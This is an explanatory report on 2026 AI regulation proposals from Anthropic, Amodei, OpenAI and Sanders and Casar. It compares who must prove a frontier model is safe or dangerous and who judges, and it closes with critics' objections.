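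There is a case for limiting the government's emergency powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. In comments quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he allowed that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit these powers because a hostile president could abuse them. But the draft would also have overridden some state laws, so the public would have lost existing protections in exchange for a power that the government could rarely use.

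According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court to block any model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". The government would still bear the burden of proof, but those conditions would be easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

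### The two essays of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that this came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the principles:

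- Developers must assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies, or private bodies they approve, must test and audit models, and the authorities can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Developers must admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
- After training a much more capable model, a developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
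- The authorities can block the training or deployment of models that reach a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The last principle changes the default. According to Hot Air, the agency would set the capability thresholds and the requirements for each, and could block a model even if it posed no imminent risk. Once Heron had crossed a threshold, its developer would have to meet the requirements or stop. It is less clear who would have to show that Heron had crossed it, which could become the main dispute when test results were ambiguous.

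The waiting period does not depend on evidence about the particular model. It begins without anyone having to prove that Heron is dangerous, and the developer can't end it early by proving that Heron is safe, although there would probably be exceptions for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. A fixed wait is easy to enforce and hard to dispute, but it would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

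OpenAI's essay of the same day, which proposed the perplexity limits described earlier, also puts the burden on the developer, who must by default stop at each threshold until it has demonstrated sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI did not say who would judge the demonstration. It wrote that interpreting the standards would take some judgement and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Unless a law or an agreement names someone else, each company would judge its own demonstration, as it does now.

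| Proposal | Who must prove | Who judges | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer supplies evidence; an assessment must find the danger | An agency, possibly through a court | "Significant risk" despite safeguards | The model goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn | The Commerce Department | A federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The model goes ahead |
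| Amodei's capability thresholds, November | The developer, once its model crosses one | An agency | The agency's requirements for that threshold | The model stops |
| Amodei's waiting period, November | Nobody | An agency can extend it | None | The developer waits |
| OpenAI's essay, November | The developer | Not named | "Sufficient safeguards" | The model stops |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Nobody can earn an exemption | Congress sets the ban | AI that surpasses human intellect | Advanced development pauses until Congress regulates it |

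### Critics on both sides

Some critics fear the regulator more than the models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator as the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a fair criticism of the November outline, although Anthropic's June framework did include court review and equal treatment of companies. Ball would rather have private organisations do much of the verification of safety claims. That would spread power more widely, but somebody would still have to decide which verifiers to trust.

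thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they would have much force. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little, and the outline does not say who would decide whether a report was good enough. Bullock agreed with many of the proposals too, but he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of the strong ones. In Common Dreams, he challenged the company to say publicly whether it would support a bill that put Amodei's principles into law.

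Others think the principles are far too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They say companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Karnofsky also started from the view that the science is immature, but concluded that companies should experiment with rough commitments. The disagreement is largely about whether companies should go ahead carefully or stop when nobody can judge the evidence.

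A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Under a ban, regulators would not have to judge whether a superintelligent model's safeguards were good enough, but they would still have to decide whether a model was superintelligent. Heron's developer would have every reason to argue that Heron fell just short. The law would need to specify who has the burden of proof on that question and what standard of proof applies.
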